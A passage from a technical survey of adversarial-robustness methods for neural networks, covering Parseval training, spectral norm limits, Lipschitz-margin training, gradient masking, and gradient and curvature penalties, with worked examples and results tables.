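The theory also gives little reason to expect the two-to-infinity norm to protect against L-infinity attacks. By the formula above, it corresponds to an attacker with an L1 budget, whereas an L-infinity attacker combines small changes to thousands of inputs. If all 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR image were equally influential, the Frobenius norm would be about 55 times the two-to-infinity norm, so the two-to-infinity penalty is relatively small when sensitivity is widely spread. Its better results probably have some other cause, such as a more favorable penalty strength or a general regularizing effect.

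### Recommender systems and robots

Tsyganov and colleagues also applied their norm to a recommender system, which predicts a score for every pair of a user and an item. They penalized the matrix of predicted scores instead of a Jacobian, so the penalty acts on the user with the largest scores overall. They tested it against an attacker who alters the model's internal representations of users and items, which is a different threat from altering an input. When these changes were moderate or large, recommendation quality declined less than with weight decay on three datasets, which covered films, businesses and scientific articles.

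In *RobustVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied what they call Jacobian regularization to robotics models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They penalize the squared gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to the observation, up to a maximum value. For a classifier, replacing the action with the correct label would give double backpropagation, so the method is closer to a loss-gradient penalty than to a penalty on all logits.

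Zhang and colleagues combined this penalty with a second one that keeps the robot's average actions from changing abruptly between updates, and trained the model by reinforcement learning with noise in its observations and actions. In simulated tasks with shifted, rotated, recolored or partly hidden images, the robot succeeded in 82.5% of attempts, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier method. When images were rotated and movements were noisy, it succeeded in 78.7%, compared with 78.2%, and in 82.1% when the training noise adapted to the model's success rate. Removing either penalty lowered the success rate. None of the tests used adversarial perturbations.

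## Parseval networks and other limits on each layer's weights

A limit on the weights applies at every input, while a Jacobian penalty applies only at the training images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested limiting the weights, and Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues turned the idea into a training method in *Parseval Networks* and tested it on adversarial examples.

### From one layer to the whole network

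Suppose a layer $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L_f$ and the next layer $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L_g$. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|g(f(x)) - g(f(x'))\| \le L_g\,\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L_g L_f\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The first step uses the definition of the Lipschitz constant for $g$, and the second uses it for $f$. Each further layer multiplies the bound by its own constant, which gives the product bound that Szegedy and colleagues used.

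When a network adds two functions, the Lipschitz constant of the result is at most the sum of their constants, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. This matters for residual networks, where each block adds its input to the output of its layers. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, bound the constant of such a block by one plus the product of its layers' constants. Even if every layer has a constant of 1, the bound doubles with each block and reaches 4,096 after 12 blocks.

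Cisse and colleagues connect the network's constant to the loss under attack. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is $p_k$ for each wrong class $k$ and $p_y - 1$ for the correct class $y$. This vector has a length of at most $\sqrt2$, which it approaches when the network gives nearly all the probability to a single wrong class. The loss is therefore a Lipschitz function of the logits, with a constant $\lambda$ of at most $\sqrt2$. If an attacker moves the image by at most $\epsilon$, the logits move by at most $\Lambda\epsilon$, where $\Lambda$ is the network's constant, and the loss rises by at most $\lambda\Lambda\epsilon$. Averaging over all images gives

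$$L_{\text{adv}} \le L + \lambda \Lambda \epsilon,$$

where $L$ is the average loss on clean images and $L_{\text{adv}}$ the average loss under the worst attack.

For example, with a clean loss of 0.2, a network constant of 1 and an L2 budget of 0.1, the loss under attack is at most 0.34. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, because the correct class has at most half of the probability, so no attack within the budget can make the network misclassify more than 49% of the images. The bound guarantees nothing at a budget of 0.35, which is about a fifth of the L2 length of changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255.

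### Parseval training

A matrix whose rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, never lengthens a vector. Mathematicians call such a matrix a Parseval tight frame, which gave the method its name. If the rows have length 1 but are not perpendicular, the matrix can lengthen a vector. For example, a matrix whose two rows are both $(1, 0)$ turns the vector $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 1)$, which is about 1.4 times as long.

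Cisse and colleagues keep the weight matrix $W$ of every hidden layer close to this state. Each training step has three parts:

1. Update all the weights with an ordinary gradient step.
2. In each hidden layer, replace $W$ with $(1+\beta)W - \beta\, W W^\top W$, where $\beta$ is a small number.
3. Wherever the network combines the outputs of several layers, replace the weights of the combination with the closest set of nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

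The correction in the second part changes only the singular values of $W$ and leaves its singular vectors alone. Multiplying out $WW^\top W$ cubes each singular value, so a singular value $s$ becomes

$$(1+\beta)\,s - \beta s^3.$$

With $\beta = 0.0003$, the value used for CIFAR-10, a singular value of 2 becomes $2.0006 - 0.0024 = 1.9982$. A value of 0.5 rises to 0.5001, and a value of 1 does not change. If nothing counteracted these corrections, about 2,400 of them would bring a singular value of 2 down to 1.1. That is about six passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, and training lasted 200 passes.

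The rows of $W$ are orthonormal when $WW^\top = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is possible only if $W$ has no more rows than columns. The paper writes $W^\top W \approx I$ instead, with an identity matrix of the wrong size. For example, the single row of $W = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ has length 1, so $WW^\top = 1$, but $W^\top W$ is a 2-by-2 matrix with 0.36 and 0.64 on its diagonal instead of ones. The slip doesn't affect training, because penalizing the distance from either condition gives the same correction, up to a constant factor. As Luo and colleagues state, $W^\top W = I$ is the right condition when $W$ has at least as many rows as columns. Either condition gives a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

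Convolutional layers need an additional step because they apply the same small filter at every position. A 3-by-3 filter uses most input values nine times, which can increase the length of the input by a factor of up to $\sqrt9 = 3$. Cisse and colleagues therefore divide the layer's output by the corresponding factor, which is $\sqrt{2k+1}$ in their one-dimensional example with filters of width $2k+1$. This is safe but often stricter than necessary. A filter with nine weights of 1/3 triples the brightness of a uniform image, so it needs the division. But a filter with a weight of 1 in the center and zeros elsewhere only copies the image, and the division cuts its brightness to a third.

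The third part of the training step deals with residual connections. A Parseval network takes a weighted average of a block's input and the output of its layers, instead of their sum. If both have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the average. The network learns the weights of the average, and the correction keeps them nonnegative with a sum of 1. For example, if a gradient step leaves them at 0.7 and 0.5, the correction subtracts 0.1 from each.

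Weight decay and the contractive penalty can reduce a layer's response to almost nothing, but the Parseval correction raises small singular values as well as lowering large ones. In a fully connected network trained with it on CIFAR-10, nearly all the singular values ended up close to 1. Cisse and colleagues also measured what share of each layer's dimensions was needed to capture 99% of the variation in its outputs. In the third hidden layer, the share was 81.9% for the Parseval network, 0.5% for a network with weight decay, and 0.4% for one with both weight decay and adversarial training. Adversarial training made the network more robust even though the network used so few dimensions, so robustness evidently does not require using more.

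### What escapes the limit

The correction applies only to hidden layers. The last layer, which produces the logits, is trained with ordinary weight decay, so neither its spectral norm nor the Lipschitz constant of the whole network has a fixed limit. Larger weights in the last layer do no harm by themselves, because they scale up the margins too. But the hidden layers' Lipschitz constants alone aren't enough to determine how far an image is from the decision boundary.

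Batch normalization is a more serious gap. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) note in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that Parseval training ignores batch normalization layers. Such a layer divides each channel of its input by the channel's standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma$. Gouk and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant of this operation is the largest ratio of $|\gamma|$ to standard deviation in any channel. A channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a scale of 1 thus amplifies changes tenfold. If rescaling a convolution makes its output three times smaller, a batch normalization layer right after it makes the output three times larger again.

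The hidden weights are also only approximately orthonormal. If the largest singular value in each of 28 layers were 1.05, the product would be 3.9. The constraint also limits the Euclidean length of changes, while the attack in the experiments limits the change to each pixel. Cisse and colleagues mention limiting the sum of the absolute weights in each row as a defense against such attacks, but they did not try it.

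### Results under a one-step attack

Cisse and colleagues trained 28-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and attacked them with FGSM. They measure the attack's size by its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the image's length to the perturbation's length. At an SNR of 40, the perturbation is 1% as long as the image, and at 33 it is about 2.2% as long. The table gives accuracy in percent.

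| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, SNR 40 | CIFAR-10, SNR 33 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, SNR 40 | CIFAR-100, SNR 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.63 | 76.62 | 67.21 | 79.70 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| Orthonormal rows only | 95.82 | 78.79 | 61.38 | 81.07 | 49.97 | 32.99 |
| Parseval | 96.28 | 81.76 | 69.10 | 80.72 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| Plain, adversarial training | 95.49 | 86.75 | 84.87 | 79.23 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
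| Parseval, adversarial training | 96.08 | 86.89 | 84.53 | 80.19 | 58.86 | 39.56 |

Parseval training improved clean accuracy on both datasets, which is unusual for a defense. On a third dataset, SVHN, it lowered clean accuracy from 98.38% to 98.13%, although the paper's text reports an improvement on all the datasets.

Accuracy under attack rose most on CIFAR-100 at an SNR of 40, by almost 11 points. On CIFAR-10 at an SNR of 33, it rose by less than 2 points, while adversarial training of the plain network added almost 18. Networks with orthonormal rows but no weighted averages were less accurate than plain ones at an SNR of 33 on both datasets. This may be because the correction keeps every layer's weights from shrinking, while the residual sums still let the bound double with each block.

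According to Cisse and colleagues, combining Parseval and adversarial training is effective against large perturbations. But on CIFAR-100 at an SNR of 33, the combination reached 39.56% accuracy, lower than either method alone, and on CIFAR-10 it was slightly worse than adversarial training alone.

All these figures come from a single-step gradient attack, so they may overstate the robustness of every network in the table. That includes the adversarially trained networks, since their training also used single-step attacks.

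### Tests with iterative attacks

Researchers who proposed rival defenses later tested the Parseval correction against stronger attacks. In *Deep Defense*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018) fine-tuned trained networks with the correction, then attacked them with PGD, using a budget of 0.1 per pixel on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10 (about 2.6/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1).

| Network | Clean, before | Clean, Parseval | PGD, before | PGD, Parseval |
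|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.31% | 98.32% | 1.19% | 1.18% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.02% | 99.10% | 26.17% | 23.06% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 79.74% | 80.48% | 21.34% | 27.91% |
| CIFAR-10, network-in-network | 89.64% | 88.20% | 34.41% | 36.59% |

The correction helped somewhat on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. The convolutional MNIST network shows why one-step tests are unreliable. Parseval training raised its accuracy from 53.9% to 66.5% at one of the FGSM budgets that Yan and colleagues tried, but its accuracy under PGD fell. Under DeepFool, the average perturbation grew from 0.18 to 0.24 in the small CIFAR-10 network and hardly changed in the other three networks. Training a finished network further may not be a fair test of a correction that works in such small steps.

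Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018), in *Laplacian Networks*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 from scratch with a much stronger correction ($\beta = 0.01$) and a fixed weight of 0.5 for each part of the averages. They confirmed that Parseval training improves clean accuracy. The thesis *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) added a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.01. The plain network's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 1.18%, and the Parseval network's fell from 89.7% to 1.72%. Under FGSM at about the same SNR of 33, Cisse and colleagues' Parseval network still classified 69% of the images correctly.

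In a similar test with a slightly smaller budget of 2/255, Finlay and Oberman's stronger gradient penalty raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 52 points. The undefended networks in the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap between a gain of 52 points and one of half a point.

Despite the small gain, truly limiting a network's Lipschitz constant may still be useful. Lassance and colleagues' network has batch normalization before nearly every convolution, so orthonormal weights did not limit its overall constant. There is also some evidence of a real benefit. *Graphs for deep learning representations* tested the plain and Parseval networks on FGSM images made for a third network, which used the rival defense. The plain network's accuracy was 61.5% and the Parseval network's was 68.2%. Misleading gradients in the Parseval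 network can't explain this difference, because the attack didn't use that network's gradients.

### Penalizing or capping the spectral norm

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, chose a softer limit. They add a penalty on the squared spectral norm of each weight matrix to the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \sigma(W_\ell)^2,$$

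where $\sigma(W_\ell)$ is the largest singular value of layer $\ell$'s weights. They estimate it by running the power method on the weight matrix. The weights change little between training steps, so it is enough to do one round per step and start from the previous result.

Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared singular values, so it shrinks the matrix in every direction. The spectral penalty acts only on the largest singular value. In a matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1, it reduces the 3 and leaves the 1s unchanged, so the layer can pass on more information for the same Lipschitz constant.

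Yoshida and Miyato wanted better accuracy on new images. When they trained a network on CIFAR-100, the loss gradient shrank on the training images but grew on the test images as the gap between training and test accuracy widened. They penalized large weight norms instead of the slope at the training images because smaller norms also reduce the bound on the slope at test images. The penalty raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.8% to 90.4% with batches of 64 images, and from 85.8% to 88.5% with batches of 4,096. They did not report accuracy under attack.

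Gouk and colleagues impose a hard limit. After each update, they compute the norm of every weight matrix and, if it exceeds a limit $\lambda$, scale the whole matrix down:

$$W \leftarrow \frac{W}{\max\!\left(1,\ \|W\|/\lambda\right)}.$$

With a limit of 2, a matrix with singular values 3 and 1 is scaled down so that they become 2 and 0.67. A matrix already within the limit is left unchanged, whereas Parseval training would pull its small singular values up to 1. A plain chain of $K$ such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\lambda^K$. The method applies the same limit to batch normalization.

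The method also works with norms other than the spectral norm. For changes measured in the L-infinity norm, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and for the L1 norm it is the largest such sum in any column. Both are quick to compute exactly. The power method underestimates the spectral norm until it converges, so a layer may exceed its limit unnoticed.

Gouk and colleagues have two objections to the spectral penalty. One is that it adds the layers' norms, although the network's bound depends on their product. This matters little, because a small sum also guarantees a small product, as in Gu and Rigazio's penalty. The more serious objection is that Yoshida and Miyato arrange a convolutional layer's filters into a matrix and use its norm, which ignores how often the layer reuses each input value. The two 3-by-3 filters in the earlier example both have a norm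 of 1 by this measure, although one of them can triple the length of its input. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that the layer's true norm is at least the norm of this matrix and at most that norm times the square root of the largest number of times the layer uses an input value. The spectral penalty uses the lower end of this range, and Parseval training uses the upper end. Gouk and colleagues avoid the problem by running the power method on the convolution itself.

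In their experiments, the hard limit consistently gave higher clean accuracy than the spectral penalty. It helped most with batch normalization. On CIFAR-100, it raised the accuracy of a 19-layer convolutional network from 64.2% to 70.2% with batch normalization, but only from 56.1% to 57.5% without it. These gains are in clean accuracy and don't measure robustness to attack.

### Why the product is usually too high

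One reason, as Szegedy and colleagues had pointed out, is that the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. With five such pairs in a row, the product is 1,024 and the true constant is still 1.

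The nonlinear units also block part of the change. Take a network with one input $x$ and two ReLU units, which computes

$$\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x|.$$

A network that computes $|x|$ with two ReLU units never has a slope steeper than 1, but the product of its layers' spectral norms gives an upper bound of 2. Its weight matrices are a column with entries 1 and −1 and a row with entries 1 and 1, each with a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$. The bound is loose because it allows for both units passing on a change at once, when only one is ever active. Square weight matrices with orthonormal rows stretch every direction equally, so they would remove the looseness caused by mismatched directions between layers, but not the looseness caused by inactive units.

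A product bound is therefore a poor estimate of how robust an ordinary network is, and a strict limit on each layer can make the network flatter than necessary. If we scale both matrices in the example down to a norm of 1, the network computes $|x|/2$, half as steep as the limit would allow. Gouk and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained small ReLU networks on points from the curve $\sin(x) + \tfrac15\cos(19x)$. With a limit of 1 per layer, the networks failed to fit even the slow sine wave, whose slope never exceeds 1. They presume that the training process is the cause, but judging by the example, the limit itself may also contribute.

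Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the product bound was about 39.9 times their estimate of the true constant in a convolutional network with ordinary training. Their estimate was the largest gradient they could find, so the real factor may be smaller if they missed steeper places. The estimated constant for the whole input space was only 1.13 times the constant near individual images, and DeepFool's perturbations were 1.82 times as large as the distance that this local constant guarantees. The product bound therefore guarantees only about an eightieth of the distance at which DeepFool succeeds, and most of the loss comes from multiplying the layers' norms. The global and local constants were nearly the same in this network, although Hein and Andriushchenko had argued for local constants because a global one is too strict.

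### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues use the product bound during training, so that the network learns to have a large margin compared with its own bound. Suppose the logits change by a vector of length at most $L\epsilon$, where $L$ bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. The gap between two logits then changes by at most $\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. No L2 perturbation shorter than

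$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\, L}$$

can therefore change the label. To make this distance at least $c$ for as many training images as possible, each training step does the following:

1. Compute the logits of each image as usual.
2. Estimate $L$ from the current weights, including batch normalization, with one round of the power method per layer.
3. Add $\sqrt2\,cL$ to the logit of every wrong class.
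4. Compute the loss from these altered logits and update the weights.

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5, the highest wrong class has a logit of 2, and $c = 1$. If $L = 1$, the wrong logit rises to 3.41 and the image still counts as correct. The guaranteed distance is $3/\sqrt2$, or about 2.1. If $L = 10$, the wrong logit rises to 16.1, and the loss is as high as for a badly misclassified image, even though the network labels this one correctly. Training can lower the loss by increasing the margin or reducing $L$.

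This closes the gap that Parseval training leaves at the last layer, because scaling up that layer multiplies the margin and $L$ by the same factor. Tsuzuku and colleagues derive a sharper version that replaces both the last layer's norm and the factor $\sqrt2$ with the length of the difference between the two classes' weight rows.

The extra computation is about the same as adding one image to each batch. A single round of the power method is accurate enough for training, but it may underestimate the norm. A guarantee therefore requires computing the norms exactly after training or adding a bound on the remaining error.

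The value of $c$ determines how much accuracy the network loses in exchange for a larger guaranteed distance. When $c$ is extremely large, the best solution is a network that gives every image the same logits. No perturbation can change these logits, but the network is useless as a classifier.

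## Whether the penalties change the function's shape or only shrink its gradient

A gradient or Jacobian penalty directly lowers a network's slope at the training images. The network becomes more robust only if the slope also stays low across the whole perturbation budget and the decision boundary moves farther from those images. These effects often occur together, but a penalty can also lower the slope at the images without producing the other two effects.

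Shrinking the gradient makes the function flatter at the image, but doesn't in itself make it more linear. A steep straight line is as linear as a flat one, and in both cases the slope at one point predicts the change at any distance.

### Two ways for a small gradient to mislead

If a linear network with two classes has a margin of 2 at an image, and the gradient of the difference between the logits has length 1, the decision boundary is 2 away from the image. With the cross-entropy loss, the input gradient has length $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 0.12. If we multiply both logits by ten, the margin becomes 20 and the input gradient falls to $10/(1+e^{20})$, or about 0.00000002. The loss is almost six million times flatter at the image, but the boundary is still 20/10 = 2 away.

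The gradient can also be small because the loss starts out flat and then curves upward. Take an attack direction and scale it so that the budget ends at a distance of 1. If the loss has a slope of 0.2 along this direction and no curvature, the attack raises it by 0.2. If the slope is only 0.02 but the curvature is 6, the attack raises the loss by

$$0.02 + \tfrac12 \times 6 = 3.02.$$

The second network's gradient at the image is a tenth of the first's, but its loss rises 15 times as much over the full distance. Its loss is the lower of the two only for the first 6% of that distance. Double backpropagation penalizes the squared slope at the image, so it would give the second network a hundredth of the first's penalty.

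### Gradient masking

Both examples can lead to gradient masking, in which an attack fails although adversarial examples exist nearby. Defensive distillation is the best-known case of the first kind. During training, it divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. After training, it drops the division, so the logits grow by that factor, as in the example. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does not stop it unless the computer rounds that gradient to zero, as happened with the distilled networks of Ross and Doshi-Velez. An attacker can get around this by replacing the loss with the difference between two logits, whose gradient grows with the logits.

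Curvature masks gradients by hiding the direction of an effective attack. Suppose the loss rises by $0.02a + 3b^2$ when an attacker changes one pixel by $a$ and another by $b$. At the unaltered image the gradient is $(0.02, 0)$, so an attack that starts there changes only the first pixel. If it starts at a random point where $b = 0.1$, the slope along the second pixel is 0.6, and the attack changes that pixel from its first step. This is one reason to run PGD from several random starting points.

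In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one machine learning conference, all of which were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of masking that follows from the defense's design. Some included steps with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and others ran computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded.

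Athalye and colleagues adapted their attack to each defense. For example, if a defense cleans up the image with a step that can't be differentiated, the attack runs that step as usual but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. If the defense is random, the attack averages many gradients. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially, and four of them fell to 0% accuracy. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the other two, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and they concluded that it does not obfuscate gradients. None of the nine defenses was a gradient penalty.

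They list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps. The longer attack is probably getting stuck.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks that use them.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images, although it should always succeed.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
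- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

A defense can also combine masking with real robustness. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), one sign of this is high accuracy under attacks that use the network's gradients but only fair accuracy under attacks that don't.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defense is sound, as Athalye and colleagues cautioned. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, a defense that passed all five checks and works by adding random noise to the network's weights. On 100 ImageNet classes, the noise seemed to raise an adversarially trained network's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%, at a budget of 4/255. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at every step, accuracy was only 44.5%, lower than without the noise.

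### Evidence on gradient-penalized networks

Training could in principle satisfy a penalty on the loss gradient just by enlarging the logits. A penalty on the Jacobian of the logits instead pushes training to shrink all the logits together, but the cross-entropy loss counteracts this.

Neither kind of rescaling can explain the DeepFool results of Jakubovitz and Giryes, because DeepFool's distance estimate doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. The longer perturbations it needed therefore suggest that the boundary moved. However, all three attacks in the paper start at the unaltered image, so strong curvature could have made them miss a shorter perturbation.

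Other evidence points to real robustness. The adversarial images that Ross and Doshi-Velez made from their penalized networks' gradients also fooled other networks, and a network trained with Finlay and Oberman's stronger penalty kept 41.3% accuracy at 8/255 against the best of four attacks. In Hoffman and colleagues' results, an attack without a size limit sometimes failed. That is one of the five warning signs of masking, but poor tuning is a likelier explanation than masking.

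*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) compared several penalties under 20-step PGD on BlockMNIST, in which each image contains a digit and an irrelevant pattern above or below it. The gradient penalty acts on the logit of the correct class, and the Hessian penalty on second derivatives.

| Training on BlockMNIST | Clean accuracy | PGD, L2 | PGD, L-infinity |
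|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.12% | 73.57% | 0.00% |
| Hessian penalty | 98.48% | 80.06% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 94.56% | 83.46% | 21.14% |
| Density penalty | 93.05% | 85.41% | 29.36% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 99.02% | 87.48% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 98.97% | 92.75% | 28.05% |

The gradient penalty kept some accuracy under an L-infinity attack that reduced the ordinary network's to zero, so it did more than defeat a single-step attack. It also lowered clean accuracy by four and a half points, while PGD training gave more robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The Hessian penalty gave no protection against the L-infinity attack. It may have been too weak, since it hardly changed clean accuracy, but the result is also consistent with the fact that a function can have little curvature and still be steep.

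The density penalty, Yang and colleagues' own method, penalizes the gradient of $\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, where $f_k$ is the logit of class $k$. They interpret this quantity, up to a constant, as the log of the probability density that the network implicitly assigns to the image. The method's success is somewhat surprising, because a sufficiently flexible network could reduce the penalty to zero without changing any prediction, by subtracting this quantity from every logit, but training evidently led to a more useful solution.

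They also measured how much adding random noise to an image changes the input gradient, and divided this by the size of the original gradient. Without this division, any penalty that shrinks the gradient would seem to make it steadier. On CIFAR-10, the density penalty did about as well on this measure as a penalty aimed at curvature.

Gradient penalties don't seem to mask gradients the way distillation does. They do improve robustness, but only against fairly small perturbations, as one would expect if the penalty lowers the function's slope but leaves much of its curvature in place.

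### Does a Jacobian penalty flatten the decision boundary?

Jakubovitz and Giryes argue that their penalty affects the curvature of the decision boundaries. They rely on earlier research which found that a single perturbation can more easily fool a network on many images when these boundaries are positively curved. They argue that a smaller Jacobian makes the curvature less positive.

The curvature of the boundary between classes 1 and 2 depends on the Hessians $H_1$ and $H_2$, the matrices of second derivatives of the two logits. Jakubovitz and Giryes replace each Hessian by a product of first derivatives, $H_k \approx g_k g_k^\top$, where $g_k$ is the gradient of the logit. Their measure of curvature then becomes

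$$x^\top (H_1 - H_2)\, x \approx (g_1^\top x)^2 - (g_2^\top x)^2 \le \|G\|_F^2\, \|x\|_2^2,$$

and the penalty lowers the Jacobian norm $\|G\|_F$ on the right.

The replacement doesn't work for their own MNIST network, which uses ReLU units. The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their Hessians are zero at almost every input, but the product $g_k g_k^\top$ is zero only if the gradient is zero. For example, let the first logit be $3x_1$ and the second 0. The boundary is the straight line $x_1 = 0$, but the approximation gives a curvature of 9 at the point $(1, 0)$. Multiplying both logits by ten raises the estimate to 900 and doesn't move the boundary.

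A similar approximation is reasonable for the loss. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) uses the Gauss-Newton matrix $G^\top H_\nu G$, where $H_\nu$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. This matrix is the exact Hessian of the loss when the network is replaced by its linear approximation. For the squared error, $H_\nu$ is the identity, so the matrix is the sum of the products $g_k g_k^\top$. These products therefore describe how the loss function bends when its input comes from a linear network, not whether the network's boundary bends.

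A smaller Jacobian reduces this part of the loss's curvature. If the probabilities stay the same, halving the Jacobian cuts this part to a quarter. But Jakubovitz and Giryes's claim about the boundary doesn't follow from this, and they didn't test it by measuring curvature or by attacking many images with one perturbation.

A ReLU network's boundary can still bend, because the slope changes abruptly where two linear pieces meet. Detecting these bends requires comparing gradients at points some distance apart.

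### Penalizing the curvature of the loss

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more passes on DeepFool images. The curvature of the loss around test images dropped sharply. Simple attacks also became almost as effective as complex ones, since additional steps gain an attacker very little when the loss is nearly linear. At a budget of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

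To see how curvature affects robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic function. Let $g$ be the input gradient, $\nu$ the largest curvature in any direction, and $c$ the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes. The length of the smallest successful L2 perturbation is then at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right).$$

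With $\|g\| = 1$ and $c = 1$, this distance approaches 1 as the curvature goes to zero. A curvature of 4 cuts it to 0.5, and a curvature of 12 to 0.33. A penalty that shrinks the gradient but leaves the curvature unchanged therefore has a limited effect. At a curvature of 4, a gradient one tenth as large raises the distance only from 0.5 to 0.68, and a gradient of zero raises it only to 0.71. Without curvature, making the gradient one tenth as large would make the distance ten times as large.

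The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 before the adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after. For two random directions, it would be about 0.02.

Their method, curvature regularization (CURE), penalizes the change in the gradient over a short step. Penalizing all curvature equally would mean averaging over many random directions, which is expensive. They use the direction of the gradient's sign instead, because it tends to be highly curved:

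1. Compute the input gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$ and take its sign. Scale the result to length 1 to get the direction $z$.
2. Compute the input gradient again at $x + hz$, where $h$ is the length of the step.
3. Add to the loss a multiple of

$$\|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|_2^2 .$$

In the earlier one-dimensional example with $h = 1$, the steep straight loss has a penalty of 0, while the gradient of the curved loss rises from 0.02 to 6.02, giving a penalty of 36. Double backpropagation instead penalizes the straight loss more than the curved one.

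The size of the step matters because a tiny step would miss the kinks of a ReLU network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set $h$ to 1.5 and say that pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, the step would change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by only 0.027. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the step would change each one by the equivalent of 6.9 brightness levels, close to the attack budget of 8. The stated scale is probably a mistake, because a scale from 0 to 1 fits their aim of measuring how the gradient varies over larger distances much better.

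They fine-tuned ordinary networks with this penalty for 20 passes through the data and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, clean | Wide ResNet, clean | ResNet-18, PGD | Wide ResNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Curvature regularization | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

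The description of these results as "on par with adversarial training" is too generous. The penalty was seven points behind in the smaller network and four in the larger one, where clean accuracy was also lower. On SVHN, it reached 28.4% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 12/255, against 33% for adversarial training. The penalty's main advantage is speed. Each update needs two backward passes for the penalty and training is short, whereas strong adversarial training needs around ten per update and starts from scratch.

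The tests for gradient masking are fairly convincing. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the Wide ResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone was weaker overall, leaving accuracy at 44.5%, although it found a stronger perturbation for a few images.

Like a gradient penalty, CURE acts only near the training images. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposes penalizing an upper bound on the curvature at every possible input. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, this bound is the sum of the layers' curvature bounds.

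### Penalizing departures from a straight line

Qin and colleagues measure directly how badly the gradient predicts the loss within the attacker's budget. Their measure of local linearity is the largest prediction error:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla\ell(x)\,\big| .$$

For any perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, the loss then changes by at most

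$$|\delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x).$$

In the one-dimensional example, the straight loss has a slope term of 0.2 and an error of 0. The curved loss has a slope term of 0.02 and an error of 3. In each case, the damage is the sum of the two terms.

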